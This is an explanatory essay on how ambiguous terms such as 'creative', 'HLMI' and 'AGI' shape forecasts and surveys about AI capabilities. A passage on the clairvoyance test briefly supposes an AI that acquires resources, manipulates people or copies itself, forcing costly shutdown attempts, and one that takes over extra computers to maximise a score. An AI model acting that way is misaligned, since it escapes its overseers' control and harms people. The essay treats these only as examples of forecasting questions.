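# Defining "creative" and other ambiguous terms before forecasting AI capabilities

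## What it means to define a term before a forecast

To define a term before a forecast is to decide what it means, and what would count as an instance of it, before anyone attaches a date or probability. This matters for any prediction about artificial intelligence (AI) that relies on a loose everyday word such as "creative" or "human-level", or on "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), the usual name for a system about as capable as a person across most kinds of mental work. People who run surveys, forecasting competitions and betting markets on AI all have to define their terms in some form, because two forecasters who understand a word differently can give opposite answers while expecting the same events.

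The word "creative" illustrates the difficulty. In December 2017 the news site Axios published short pieces on computers and creativity by six contributors. Ed Newton-Rex, founder of the music software company Jukedeck, argued in *Computers are already creative* that computers should be judged by their output. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, had won a game against a top player with a move that ran against expert advice, and people would probably call such a move creative if a human had made it. Tony McCaffrey, chief technology officer of Innovation Accelerator, addressed a different question in *Computers and humans and super-creativity* (2017), which was whether computers would replace human creativity and whether people would keep their jobs. His conclusion that computers "cannot completely take over creativity and innovation" seems to contradict Newton-Rex, but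 Newton-Rex also wrote that creative AI "won't replace human creativity". McCaffrey took it for granted that computer creativity exists, and argued only that it has blind spots, as human creativity does.

Oded Ben-Tal, a composer and researcher at Kingston University, wrote a piece titled "Our definition of creativity will change". The title is a prediction about a word, not a more cautious version of the claim that AI is "already creative". It could come true without any improvement in machines if people used the word more loosely, and machines could improve enormously without the definition changing. Anyone who gives a date for creative AI therefore has to decide whether to use the word's current meaning or the meaning it will have by then.

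The other three contributors considered further questions. In *thy commitment, decorated with Joy, begins to speak briskly*, the complexity theorist Simon DeDeo judged creativity by what a work enables other people to do. Jesse Engel of Google Brain wrote about AI as a tool in *Augmenting human creativity*, so his claim is about what people will create. Simon Colton, who had spent 20 years writing software for creative work, doubted in *Machines will be creative for, with and despite us* that the matter could ever be settled. He called creativity "essentially contested", the philosopher W. B. Gallie's phrase for a concept whose meaning people never stop disputing.

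AI has improved, but people still disagree about what "creative" means. Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?* reports a study by David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation, who used the standard definition in psychology (original and effective) and put the ceiling for AI somewhere between amateur and professional. Gor Gasparyan, who runs a digital agency, objected that this definition undervalues novelty, and said that 80% of the time AI models gave his staff keywords and connections that were new to them. The two could accept each other's findings and still disagree about whether AI is creative, because they weigh novelty differently. Cropley's claim that AI will "never" pass his ceiling also applies only "under current design principles", a condition that is easy to lose when someone repeats the claim as a forecast.

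### What each kind of exercise needs from the wording

*Asking Better Questions* (Dardaman and Gupta, 2023) breaks a forecast into three steps: someone defines a question with clear criteria, people submit numerical estimates, and someone works out which estimate was most correct. Not every exercise reaches the last step, and a vague word can go unnoticed in those that don't.

In an expert survey, a researcher sends the same questions to many specialists and reports the spread of their answers. Often nobody scores the answers, so a survey can use an undefined word and still produce a precise-looking median year. Respondents usually can't ask what the researcher meant, so each one decides alone what the word means. The questionnaire therefore has to include the definition. In surveys of AI researchers, changing the definition has moved the median by decades.

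In a Delphi panel, a small group answers questions anonymously over several rounds. Between rounds, an organiser circulates the answers and the reasons for them, and members may revise their estimates. The wording has to stay the same from one round to the next. If a term is undefined, the estimates may converge because members have come to read it the same way, rather than because they have come to expect the same thing.

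Forecasting tournaments are stricter because they keep score. The best-known example was started in 2011 by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and won by the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. It used the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives 80% to "AI will be creative by 2035", a ruling of yes gives a score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and a ruling of no gives 0.8² = 0.64, sixteen times as high. If the ruling depends on what "creative" means, the score measures whether the forecaster happened to guess the judge's definition.

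In a prediction market, such as Kalshi or Polymarket, people bet money on an outcome, and the price serves as a collective estimate of its probability. Metaculus and Good Judgment Open also collect forecasts, but reward accuracy with reputation. A market contract pays out according to its written terms, even if traders understood its title differently. When those terms are vague, the price reflects both how likely the event is and how likely the market's operator is to decide that it counts, and an outside reader cannot easily separate the two.

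### From a word to something that can be checked

A forecasting question asks about the future in a way that people can answer with a probability or a date. For example, one that Dardaman and Gupta take from Metaculus asks when an AI will score in the top 2% on an entrance test for Mensa, the high-IQ society. "How will AI change art?" is not a forecasting question in this sense, because neither a probability nor a date would answer it.

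Operationalisation means replacing an abstract term with an observable event or measurement that stands for it. For example, *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, a set of guidelines for people who propose research questions, replaces the question of whether the United States will "decline as a world power" with whether it will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050. In computer science, this step is often implicit. Levent notes in *Definitions of Creativity & How They Shape AI Creative Tools* that the definitions computer scientists use are "often operationalized in benchmarks", so a researcher who uses a benchmark also adopts someone's definition.

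Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide, after the fact, how a forecasting question is answered. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) includes them even for human extinction, a term that seems to need no definition. Its question counts as a yes if the world's population falls below 5,000 at any time before 2100 and AI is a proximate cause. A prediction in the Deccan Herald has no such criteria. The speaker, who had worked on computer-written novels for well over ten years, expected to produce 100,000-word novels within two to three years that "most people would consider to be creative". Nobody could score this forecast, even though it has a deadline, because it doesn't specify which people would be asked, whether they would have read the book, or whether they would know how it was produced.

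A proxy is a measurable event or score used in place of the quality one cares about. The World Economic Forum's *AI will write a best-seller by 2049, experts predict* (2018) uses best-seller status, which is easy to verify from sales. But sales also depend on marketing and curiosity, and the first novel that a publisher advertises as the work of a machine might sell well because it is the first. The novel might still not count as creative by the standard of the economist David Galenson, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Can a machine be creative?*, who asks whether machines will do new things "that are actually used" and change how others work.

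### The clairvoyance test

The usual way to check a question's wording is the clairvoyance test, which means considering whether someone who sees the future perfectly could answer the question without asking what it means. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, says that a question passes when it resolves within a set time and leaves "no room for much debate" about who was on the right side.

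*'Operationalizable' questions* gives an example of a question that fails the clairvoyant test, which it credits to Tetlock: "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The question fails because it gives no rule for telling one AI goal from another. Suppose a program is instructed to maximise a score and takes over extra computers to do so. A clairvoyant who saw every step still could not say whether acquiring computers was a new goal or a means to the old one.

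McCaslin and colleagues wrote a related question that comes much closer to passing. In summary, it resolves as yes if, by 2050, developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI, at a cost above $5 million, after it has shown power-seeking behaviour such as acquiring significant resources, manipulating people or copying itself. An outsider can check whether developers attempted a shutdown and how much it cost. However, a system with its own goals would not count if nobody noticed it or if someone switched it off cheaply.

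Even a clairvoyant who had seen everything up to the deadline would have to ask clarifying questions before answering "Will AI be creative by 2035?"

Qubit's *Kreatív-e az AI?* (2026), an article in Hungarian, says that "AI" is a collective name for many separate systems and that people wrongly talk about it as a single being. It suggests asking instead whether a machine or a piece of software can be creative. That is an improvement, but "can" is also ambiguous, since one striking poem in a million attempts would show that a machine can write one. The guidelines on operationalizable questions gave one draft question 3 out of 10 partly because it used the word "could", which might mean a probability of 10%, or of 0.1%, or merely that someone can imagine the event happening.

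The clairvoyant would also want to know how much help the machine may have. Qubit observes that a written prompt never fixes every detail of a picture, so the software always decides some of them itself, and that a user who specified every pixel would have no reason to use it. Because the machine always has some freedom, the question writer has to say how much is enough.

The answer also depends on what "creative" means. On Newton-Rex's reading, the answer was already yes in 2017, so nothing remains to forecast. On DeDeo's, the clairvoyant has to look for later artists and scientists who adopted something from the machine's work. Even "by 2035" is ambiguous, since it could mean the first or last day of that year.

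This version does far better on the clairvoyance test, because the list and the publisher's statement are both public: "Before 1 January 2036, will a novel appear on the New York Times hardcover fiction list whose publisher states that software wrote the entire text?" But the test doesn't measure whether the answer would matter to someone who wondered about creative machines. Tetlock describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance, because questions that resolve cleanly tend to be about small things, and the big things people want to know about do not fit into a tournament. His remedy is to ask a cluster of small questions that each bear a little on the large one. For "Will China become more aggressive?" he would ask about naval clashes, fishing rights and defence spending, among other indicators. The political scientist Margaret Levi, who was in the audience, objected that such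 events might not add up to aggression. Tetlock conceded that they might not, and claimed only that they would tip the debate one way or the other. He also mentioned that a question can keep the vague word if it asks forecasters to predict what a panel of experts will say when the time comes.

Relevance is partly measurable. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 24 people about which events would change their minds about extinction, and turned those events into 75 resolvable questions. Eight superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) then estimated how far each answer would shift their own views. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms. The sample of eight is small, and they were predicting their own reactions, but the gap suggests that question writers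 who start from what is easy to check produce questions that are much less relevant than they could be.

Forecasters can also misread a clear question. The Good Judgment Project asked whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. A clairvoyant could have answered that without hesitation. Tetlock recalls that some forecasters read it as "did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. The investigators did find polonium, which could have got there in several ways.

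### Turing's substitution

Alan Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" is the best-known example of replacing a vague question about machines with a clearer one. Turing judged "Can machines think?" too unclear to be worth discussing and replaced it with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to tell which is which. He could then make a forecast with a date, a time limit and a threshold. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the right one after five minutes.

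The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had raised the objection in 1949, before Turing's paper was published, and he based it on creativity. He said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. For someone who means that by "thinking", success at the game is irrelevant, and Turing has changed the subject. Turing replied that, by so strict a standard, nobody could be sure that other people think either. This counts against Jefferson's standard of proof, but it doesn't show that success at the game is the same thing as thinking. Turing himself allowed that a machine might do something worth calling thinking and still lose.

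Turing also made a second, less quoted forecast that by the end of the century, usage would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. This is a claim about the word, like Ben-Tal's. Turing kept it separate from his forecast about the game, so one could be wrong even if the other was right.

Turing's test has since become a forecasting question through a public bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor on whether a machine will pass a version of it by 2029. In the study by McCaslin and colleagues, superforecasters rated the bet at 0.27% of the highest possible informativeness about extinction from AI, compared with 6.34% for the best question from the interviews. The test may still be a good sign of thinking, but a proxy chosen for one purpose may be nearly useless for another.

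### The order of the work

The question writer's first job is to choose a meaning, because a writer who starts with a convenient measure, such as sales, ends up defining the term by that measure. The writer can then look for a measure that tracks the chosen meaning and write the resolution criteria around it, with a deadline and a rule for doubtful cases. The next step is to test the question on a few readers, since the writers of the Arafat question would not have found its flaw by checking it themselves. At the deadline somebody has to rule on the outcome, and for creativity people dispute who is entitled to do so. UOC's *How does AI alter creativity and authorship?* reports that a review of 40 influential papers found scholars turning from whether AI is creative to who has the authority to say so. Comparison with other people's forecasts comes last, because two dates for creative AI can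 be compared only once it is clear what each forecaster was predicting.

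## How differing definitions produce inconsistent predictions

Suppose an organiser asks 90 people for the probability that AI will be creative by 2035, and doesn't define "creative". Thirty of them judge a machine by its output, as Newton-Rex does. They think existing software already qualifies, so they answer 100%. Another thirty follow DeDeo in looking for later artists and scientists who build on a machine's work, and they answer 40%. The other thirty agree with Jefferson that a machine has to write its sonnet because of emotions it feels, and they answer 2%. The organiser publishes the mean:

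(100 + 40 + 2) / 3 ≈ 47%

The panel's figure of about 50% averages the probabilities of three different events, so it isn't really the probability of anything, and nobody on the panel believes it. A reader would nonetheless take it to mean that creative AI by 2035 is about as likely as not.

The median depends on the mix of definitions in the panel, though it has the advantage of being an answer that someone gave. It is 40% only because the people who judge by influence give the middle estimate. If the people who judge by output grew from a third of the panel to just over half, the median would jump to 100%. The mean would change too, reaching 60.5% if half the panel judged by output and a quarter held each of the other views. An organiser who ran the panel twice could therefore report a 13-point rise in the mean when only the use of the word had changed, which is the kind of change that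 Turing and Ben-Tal both predicted.

A standard result in probability, the law of total variance, splits the spread of answers into a part that lies between definitions and a part that remains among people who share one. Write F for a panellist's forecast and D for the definition that the panellist has in mind. Then

Var(F) = Var(E[F | D]) + E[Var(F | D)]

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Var(E[F | D]) measures how much the mean answer varies from one definition to another. E[Var(F | D)] is the variance among people who share a definition, averaged across the definitions.

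In the panel above, all the disagreement is between people using different definitions. The three answers are 52.7, 7.3 and 45.3 points from the mean, so the variance is (52.7² + 7.3² + 45.3²) / 3, or about 1,628, and the standard deviation is about 40 points. In a real panel, people who share a definition would also disagree. If half of those who look for influence answered 20% and half 60%, and those who require feeling split evenly between 1% and 3%, the variances within the three groups would be 0, 400 and 1, which average about 134. The total variance would rise to about 1,761, and about 92% of it would still come from the difference in definitions.

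Adding a definition to the questionnaire might not remove 92% of the disagreement. The standard deviation would fall from 42 points to 20 if the organiser told everyone to judge by influence and they all answered like those who already do. But people choose their own readings, and the choice may depend on what they expect. Someone may judge by output because recent software impresses them, and may say 70% even when told to judge by influence. The formula divides up the spread but does not show what causes it, so a researcher would have to assign definitions at random to measure their effect on forecasts.

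### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has come closest to this in its surveys of AI researchers, where random subsets of respondents often get different versions of a question on the same topic. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest round, from autumn 2023. Its 2,778 respondents had all published in the previous year at one of six leading AI research venues. The round before it, in summer 2022, had 738 respondents from two of those venues.

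The researchers used two definitions to ask when machines would outperform people at everything. They asked 1,714 people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL), which exists "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". The FAOL question then restates this as whether machines that outdo people in each occupation "could be built". The researchers told both groups to ignore anything for which being human is an intrinsic advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption".

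Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a cumulative gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The "50% date" is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%, so it can hide the same problem as the 47% above. If half the respondents were certain the event would come in 2030 and half were certain of 2100, the average would stay at 50% for the seventy years in between.

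AI Impacts has now run the survey four times. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), in a later version published in a journal in October 2025, also gives the FAOL date from 2016. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, with 1,580 respondents in the analysis. The figures for that round come from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site.

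| Survey taken | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| Summer 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in 2022. AI Impacts first reported that figure, and small changes to its code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060.)

The dates seem to be in the wrong order. An accountant's job consists of tasks such as checking invoices and advising clients, and fitting these together is arguably one more task. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left over. HLMI looks like the more demanding condition, if anything, because "every task" includes tasks that belong to no occupation. The FAOL wording also seems a little more lenient, since it is enough that the machines "could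 be built". If HLMI implies FAOL, then for any year *t*,

P(FAOL by *t*) ≥ P(HLMI by *t*)

In the 2023 round, the average probability of HLMI reaches 50% in 2047, so the average for FAOL should be at least 50% by then, but it doesn't reach 50% until 2116. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual had to contradict themselves. But the subsets were random and large enough that the people asked about FAOL are very unlikely to have simply been that much more sceptical about AI to begin with.

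Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. If HLMI and FAOL are the same event, the gap is a framing effect, meaning that the way the question was asked changed the answers. They also suggest several reasons respondents might have understood the two as different events, beginning with the relationship between "tasks" and "occupations", which they call debatable. Perhaps people who read "task" think of something short and self-contained, and not of the judgement needed to combine tasks into a job.

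Another suggested explanation is that only respondents to the HLMI question were instructed to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Respondents to the FAOL question could consider wars and other disasters. This could explain a large gap only if they thought such a disruption fairly likely.

The order of the questions may matter more. Before the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to become automatable. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they gave a date for all occupations, and thinking through examples may have made full automation seem further away.

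Another suggestion is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Among the respondents' hard cases, the most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77. Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media came fifth with 39. Most work in these three categories isn't manual. In another part of the survey, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within just 17 years. Physical work may explain some of the gap, but it probably doesn't explain most of it.

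The remaining possible explanation is adoption. Respondents may have read the FAOL question as asking when machines will in fact have taken over all jobs, although the wording told them not to. This is plausible because professional readers have made the same mistake. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the FAOL estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which the question explicitly excludes. Language models drafted most of the report and human researchers checked and revised it, but the misreading remained.

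The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates fell from 104 years to 56 as both dates moved closer, whereas it would have stayed the same if respondents were adding a fixed delay for adoption. But measured from the time of each survey, FAOL has been about four times as far away as HLMI in each of the last three rounds (93 years against 24 in 2023, and 74 against 18 in 2024). It is as if respondents were stretching their timescale, which could mean that they expect adoption to speed up too, or that they have only a vague sense that all jobs will take much longer than all tasks. The gap is also much smaller for the 10% dates, which in 2023 were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

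For a third estimate, the researchers asked respondents what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it. Projecting this forward without any acceleration gave a median of 19 years, which Grace and colleagues note is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. This somewhat supports the earlier date, although reaching human level in one's own area is easier than reaching it at every task.

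### The same definition in two formats

Question format also affected the survey answers, independently of definitions. Half of the respondents answered in a "fixed-probabilities" format, giving the number of years until an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half answered in a "fixed-years" format, usually giving the probability that the event would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person kept the same format for the whole survey. Both formats collect points on a curve of probability over time, so someone with settled views should produce the same curve in either.

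In 2023 the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities format and 34 years away in the fixed-years format, although the definition of HLMI was identical and only the form of the answer differed. So on average, the half of the sample given the first format thought HLMI was more likely than not within 20 years, while the other half thought it was less likely than not. The researchers found a difference in the same direction in 2016 and 2022. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they give them equal weight. Using only one would have moved the headline date from 2047 to either 2040 or 2057.

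People who have no firm view may take their sense of scale from the numbers in the question. Someone asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years may feel that an ordinary answer leaves much doubt at 20, while someone asked for the year when the probability reaches 50% can pick any year. The surveys don't test this explanation.

The difference between the formats is larger than the change over time that attracted most attention, when the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Format doesn't explain that change, because both rounds used both formats. Even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was below the combined 2022 figure of 37 years. Comparing two rounds with the same wording and formats can be informative even when neither date is very reliable. But if one survey fixed the years and the other fixed the probabilities, the format alone could throw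 the comparison off by a factor of two, apart from any difference in definitions.

### Two surveys from 2026

The AI Impacts surveys used more than one definition, but Cybernews used only one definition of AGI and still received answers across almost the whole possible range. According to Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. Of the respondents, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% (four people) said that it cannot be achieved.

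People can interpret the definition differently because it doesn't specify how wide a "wide range" is, whether the system has to match a well-trained person at every task in the range or only at most of them, or how reliable it has to be. People who say that AGI exists and people who say that it is years away are looking at roughly the same systems, so their disagreement about whether AGI exists today must be about what those systems can do or how much is enough. The four who answered that AGI is impossible may have added a requirement such as understanding or consciousness, since it would be odd to rule out competence at a wide range of tasks forever. That is a guess, and four people are too few to support a general conclusion.

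A stricter definition clearly lowered the share of respondents who said the technology already exists. Cybernews also asked about artificial superintelligence, a system that considerably surpasses the best human experts across a wide range of intellectual fields, and only 5.9% said it already exists.

Wording can't explain all of the disagreement in the Cybernews results, however. Respondents also disagreed about the technology, with 52.4% saying that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% that current methods are sufficient, and 26.2% that they might be. About 54 of the 103 respondents said that a breakthrough is needed, and about 68 said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, so at least 19 must have said both. Most of them presumably expect the breakthrough soon, and they could share a pessimist's definition of AGI and still give a date decades earlier.

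The other survey compares an AI company's staff with the US public. In August 2026, Anthropic, which develops the AI system Claude, polled 1,334 of its staff, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of the staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. When Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September, the figure was 44%.

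People can read "Nobel-level" very differently. One person may think of a result that specialists consider good enough for a prize, and another of a result that actually wins one, which often takes decades. People may also disagree on whether a discovery belongs to the AI if scientists chose the problem and checked the answer. If Anthropic's staff read the term more generously, some of the 52-point difference would come from differing definitions.

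There is some evidence that differing definitions aren't the main reason for the gap between the two groups' predictions. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group surveyed thought a current system could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. About nine in ten of the staff thought AI would do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. If the staff had a laxer idea of what counts as doing a study, more of them than of the public should have said that AI can do it already. Their similar answers about current systems suggest that the two groups mainly disagree about how fast AI will progress.

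This check has limits because the two groups' agreement about the present is about scientific studies, and the staff could still have a laxer idea of what is "Nobel-level". The groups could also give the same answer about today for different reasons, if the staff know of more capable systems than the public does but apply a stricter standard. IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*, a Chinese report that relays Business Insider, notes that Anthropic's staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models that the company hasn't released.

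Another question in the survey shows how the same words can produce different answers when they refer to different things. The staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, and US workers expected 28%. But "my own work" means a different job for each respondent, and more of the public do manual or service work. This difference in jobs explains only a small part of the gap. TecnoAndroid reports 33% for US workers in computing, engineering and science, and 40% for those among them who use AI regularly. Comparing the staff with these regular users reduces the gap by about a quarter, from 47 points to 35. The rest must have other causes, such as what the staff see at work or the outlook that led them to join an AI company. They also have an interest in the answer, because Anthropic sells AI and its value depends on what people expect of it.

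### How much of the disagreement is about words

The RAND report concludes that unclear definitions cause some, but not all, of the disagreement about AGI. Sarma and colleagues accept that much of the apparent disagreement arises because people have different targets in mind: what systems can do, how far organisations have deployed them, or how far they have transformed society. They also point to the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL, which is far larger than the ten to fifteen years they attribute to question framing within a single definition. (For HLMI in 2023, the gap between the two framings was slightly larger, at 17 years.) Yet they observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive.

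Everyone who received the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the AI Impacts survey read the same definition, but their answers still varied widely. Respondents who had taken their undergraduate degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. This could reflect different experiences or institutions, and perhaps some difference in how people read the English, though a difference in reading is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

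Sarma and colleagues also argue that the disagreement isn't only about words, because forecasts have moved in the same direction under every definition they consider. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates for both HLMI and FAOL moved earlier. On Metaculus, forecasts for "weak" and "strong" AGI have both dropped from about 50 years away to about five. Readers can therefore tell that forecasters expect advanced AI sooner than they used to without settling what AGI means, but they need a definition to get a date. The RAND report itself compares prediction markets and models based on computing power, which centre on the 2030s, with the survey's 2047 for HLMI. Its own definition of AGI requires competence at "most economically valuable work", whereas HLMI requires every task, so an unknown part of the gap between those dates comes from the difference in definitions.

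Disagreement about words is hard to separate from disagreement about events, because printing a definition doesn't ensure that people use it. In the hypothetical panel, D stood for the definition a person has in mind, but a researcher controls only the one on the page. Respondents may skim the question and give a probability for their general impression of it, as some of Tetlock's forecasters did with the question about Arafat's remains. A respondent who sees "full automation of labor" may likewise give a date for a world in which nobody has a job, regardless of what the definition says about feasibility.

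If respondents keep using their own definitions even when a survey supplies one, the results can make disagreement about the future look larger than it is. Conversely, when respondents are free to choose a definition, optimists may choose a generous one, and a disagreement about AI will then look like a disagreement about the meaning of the word.

The AI Impacts surveys contain another hint that respondents answer from a general impression. The researchers asked about specific tasks as well as HLMI and FAOL, from folding laundry to writing a song that could pass for a famous singer's. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both 2022 and 2023, the 50% dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Over the same period, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48. Compared with 2016, the dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare had moved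 later, while the date for "every task" had moved 14 years earlier.

These answers don't strictly contradict each other. Most of the specific tasks were expected within about ten years, so they could move a little later without delaying the last task. But people who dated HLMI by asking which task would take longest would probably not have revised that date so much while leaving the tasks almost where they were. In 2023 the 50% point for solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 27 years away, three years later than the 24 years given for all tasks together. Those two dates can also be consistent, since a machine could be better than any mathematician and still not solve a problem that has defeated them all. Still, 24 years leaves little margin for a definition that covers all the work people do, and it looks more like a date for "very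 advanced AI" than an answer to the question as written.

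## Choosing which meaning of "creative" to forecast

A question writer who wants forecasts about creativity, rather than about "very advanced AI" in general, has to pick one meaning of the word and use it consistently. Most researchers start from the standard definition, which says that something is creative if it is both original and effective. The psychologists Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger summarised it that way in 2012, after their colleagues had spent decades using phrases such as "novelty and value" or "novelty and appropriateness". By this standard, a chair that nobody can sit on isn't creative even if it is original, and neither is an exact copy of a comfortable chair, which is effective but not original.

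The standard definition of creativity is vague, perhaps deliberately. Colin (2017), in *Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity*, suggests that researchers who disagreed about creativity could agree only on a definition that didn't settle their disagreements. He finds two ambiguities in the definition.

Something is original only relative to a group or a history, which Colin calls the context, and effective only relative to goals or values, which he calls the norm. Betty, a New Caledonian crow, made a tool to reach some food. She had never made such a tool or seen another crow make one, so it was original for her, and it worked. When people call Vincent van Gogh creative, they compare him with the whole history of art and apply the norms of today's critics. Colin thinks these are different concepts of creativity, not different amounts of the same thing. Two people could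 both accept the standard definition and still give dates for creative AI that are decades apart, because one has Betty in mind and the other Van Gogh.

The other ambiguity is who decides what counts as creative. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi held that Van Gogh became creative only when enough art experts felt that his paintings had something important to contribute, which happened after his death. It would be simpler to say that Van Gogh was uncreative by his contemporaries' norms and creative by later ones. Colin guesses that Csikszentmihalyi rejected this because an artist can change the norms people use to judge the work. He cites Marcel Proust, who wrote that people at first refused to see the women in Renoir's pictures as women, but later began to see Renoirs in the street.

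This is awkward for a forecaster because nobody can write down in advance the norms that a radical work will create. If an AI did what Renoir did, experts might say in 2035 that its work wasn't creative and in 2065 that it was, so the question has to name the judges and the year they judge. The problem mostly goes away for more ordinary creativity, such as solving puzzles in a psychology laboratory, where researchers have no reason to wait for later generations' judgment.

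Some writers add a third requirement, that the work be surprising. This can only delay the date or leave it unchanged, because any work that meets all three requirements also meets the first two. It may make little difference in practice. *Evaluating AI Musical Creativity* (Rossignol, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) cites an experiment in which 43 listeners judged unfinished pieces of music. Novelty and value were enough to predict how creative the listeners found a piece, and their ratings of novelty and surprise were statistically indistinguishable. The paper keeps surprise anyway, on the grounds that a finished piece can be unlike all earlier music and still be predictable from one bar to the next.

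### New to whom, and new in what way

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in human history. In Boden's *Creativity in a Nutshell*, a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare had the idea first, but the girl still had to think of it herself. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) gives an example of historical novelty, a three-dimensional silicon chip that an AI program designed in the early 1980s. The design received a patent, which requires that an invention not be obvious to a skilled person.

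An idea that is new to history is also new to its maker, so AI can't achieve historical novelty before personal novelty. But personal novelty may be harder for a forecaster to check. A forecaster can ask the girl whether she has read *Macbeth*, but checking a language model would require searching an enormous quantity of training text, which its developer may not have published. For historical novelty, a forecaster can look for a public, dated event such as a patent, although an earlier version of the invention could still turn up.

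Boden also distinguished three ways of arriving at a new idea. One is to combine familiar ideas, as William Harvey did when he described the heart as a pump. Another is to explore an accepted style by making something that its rules allowed but nobody had yet made. Her computer example of this is AARON, a program for drawing and colouring pictures that the artist Harold Cohen developed from the late 1960s. Cohen called himself a first-class colourist and AARON a world-class one, and said it came up with colour schemes he wouldn't have had the courage to use.

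The third way is to change the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Chemists who assumed organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms could not have described benzene correctly, because benzene is a ring. Friedrich von Kekulé dropped the assumption, and other chemists spent many years exploring what followed.

The question "Will AI change the rules of a style?" is less definite than it seems because, as Boden concedes, there is no clear line between exploring a style and changing it. Any change of rule, however trivial, permits something that the old rules excluded, and even amateur painters make small changes. Someone still has to judge whether a given change is superficial or fundamental. The question also sets a higher bar than people may realise, because most professional artists never change the rules. Boden says that the vast majority of what even historically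 creative artists and scientists do is exploration, and that Mozart spent most of his time on it.

Asking for a separate date for each of the three is useful because their order isn't obvious. In 2009 Boden thought that combining ideas was the hardest for computers, although it is the easiest for people. A computer could pair up ideas forever, but it lacked the knowledge of the world needed to tell an apt pairing from a pointless one. Her best example of what programs could do was JAPE, which made riddles such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Language models have since picked up much of that knowledge from text, so her ranking probably no longer holds. A forecaster who had treated creativity as one ability would have had no way to express that change.

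### Judging the product or the process

Any of these meanings can describe a product or the process that produced it. In the psychologist Teresa Amabile's view, a product is creative if judges find it novel for its field and appropriate to some task, and they don't need to know where it came from. Her definition is useful to question writers because an outsider can apply it to both people and software without knowing how the software works.

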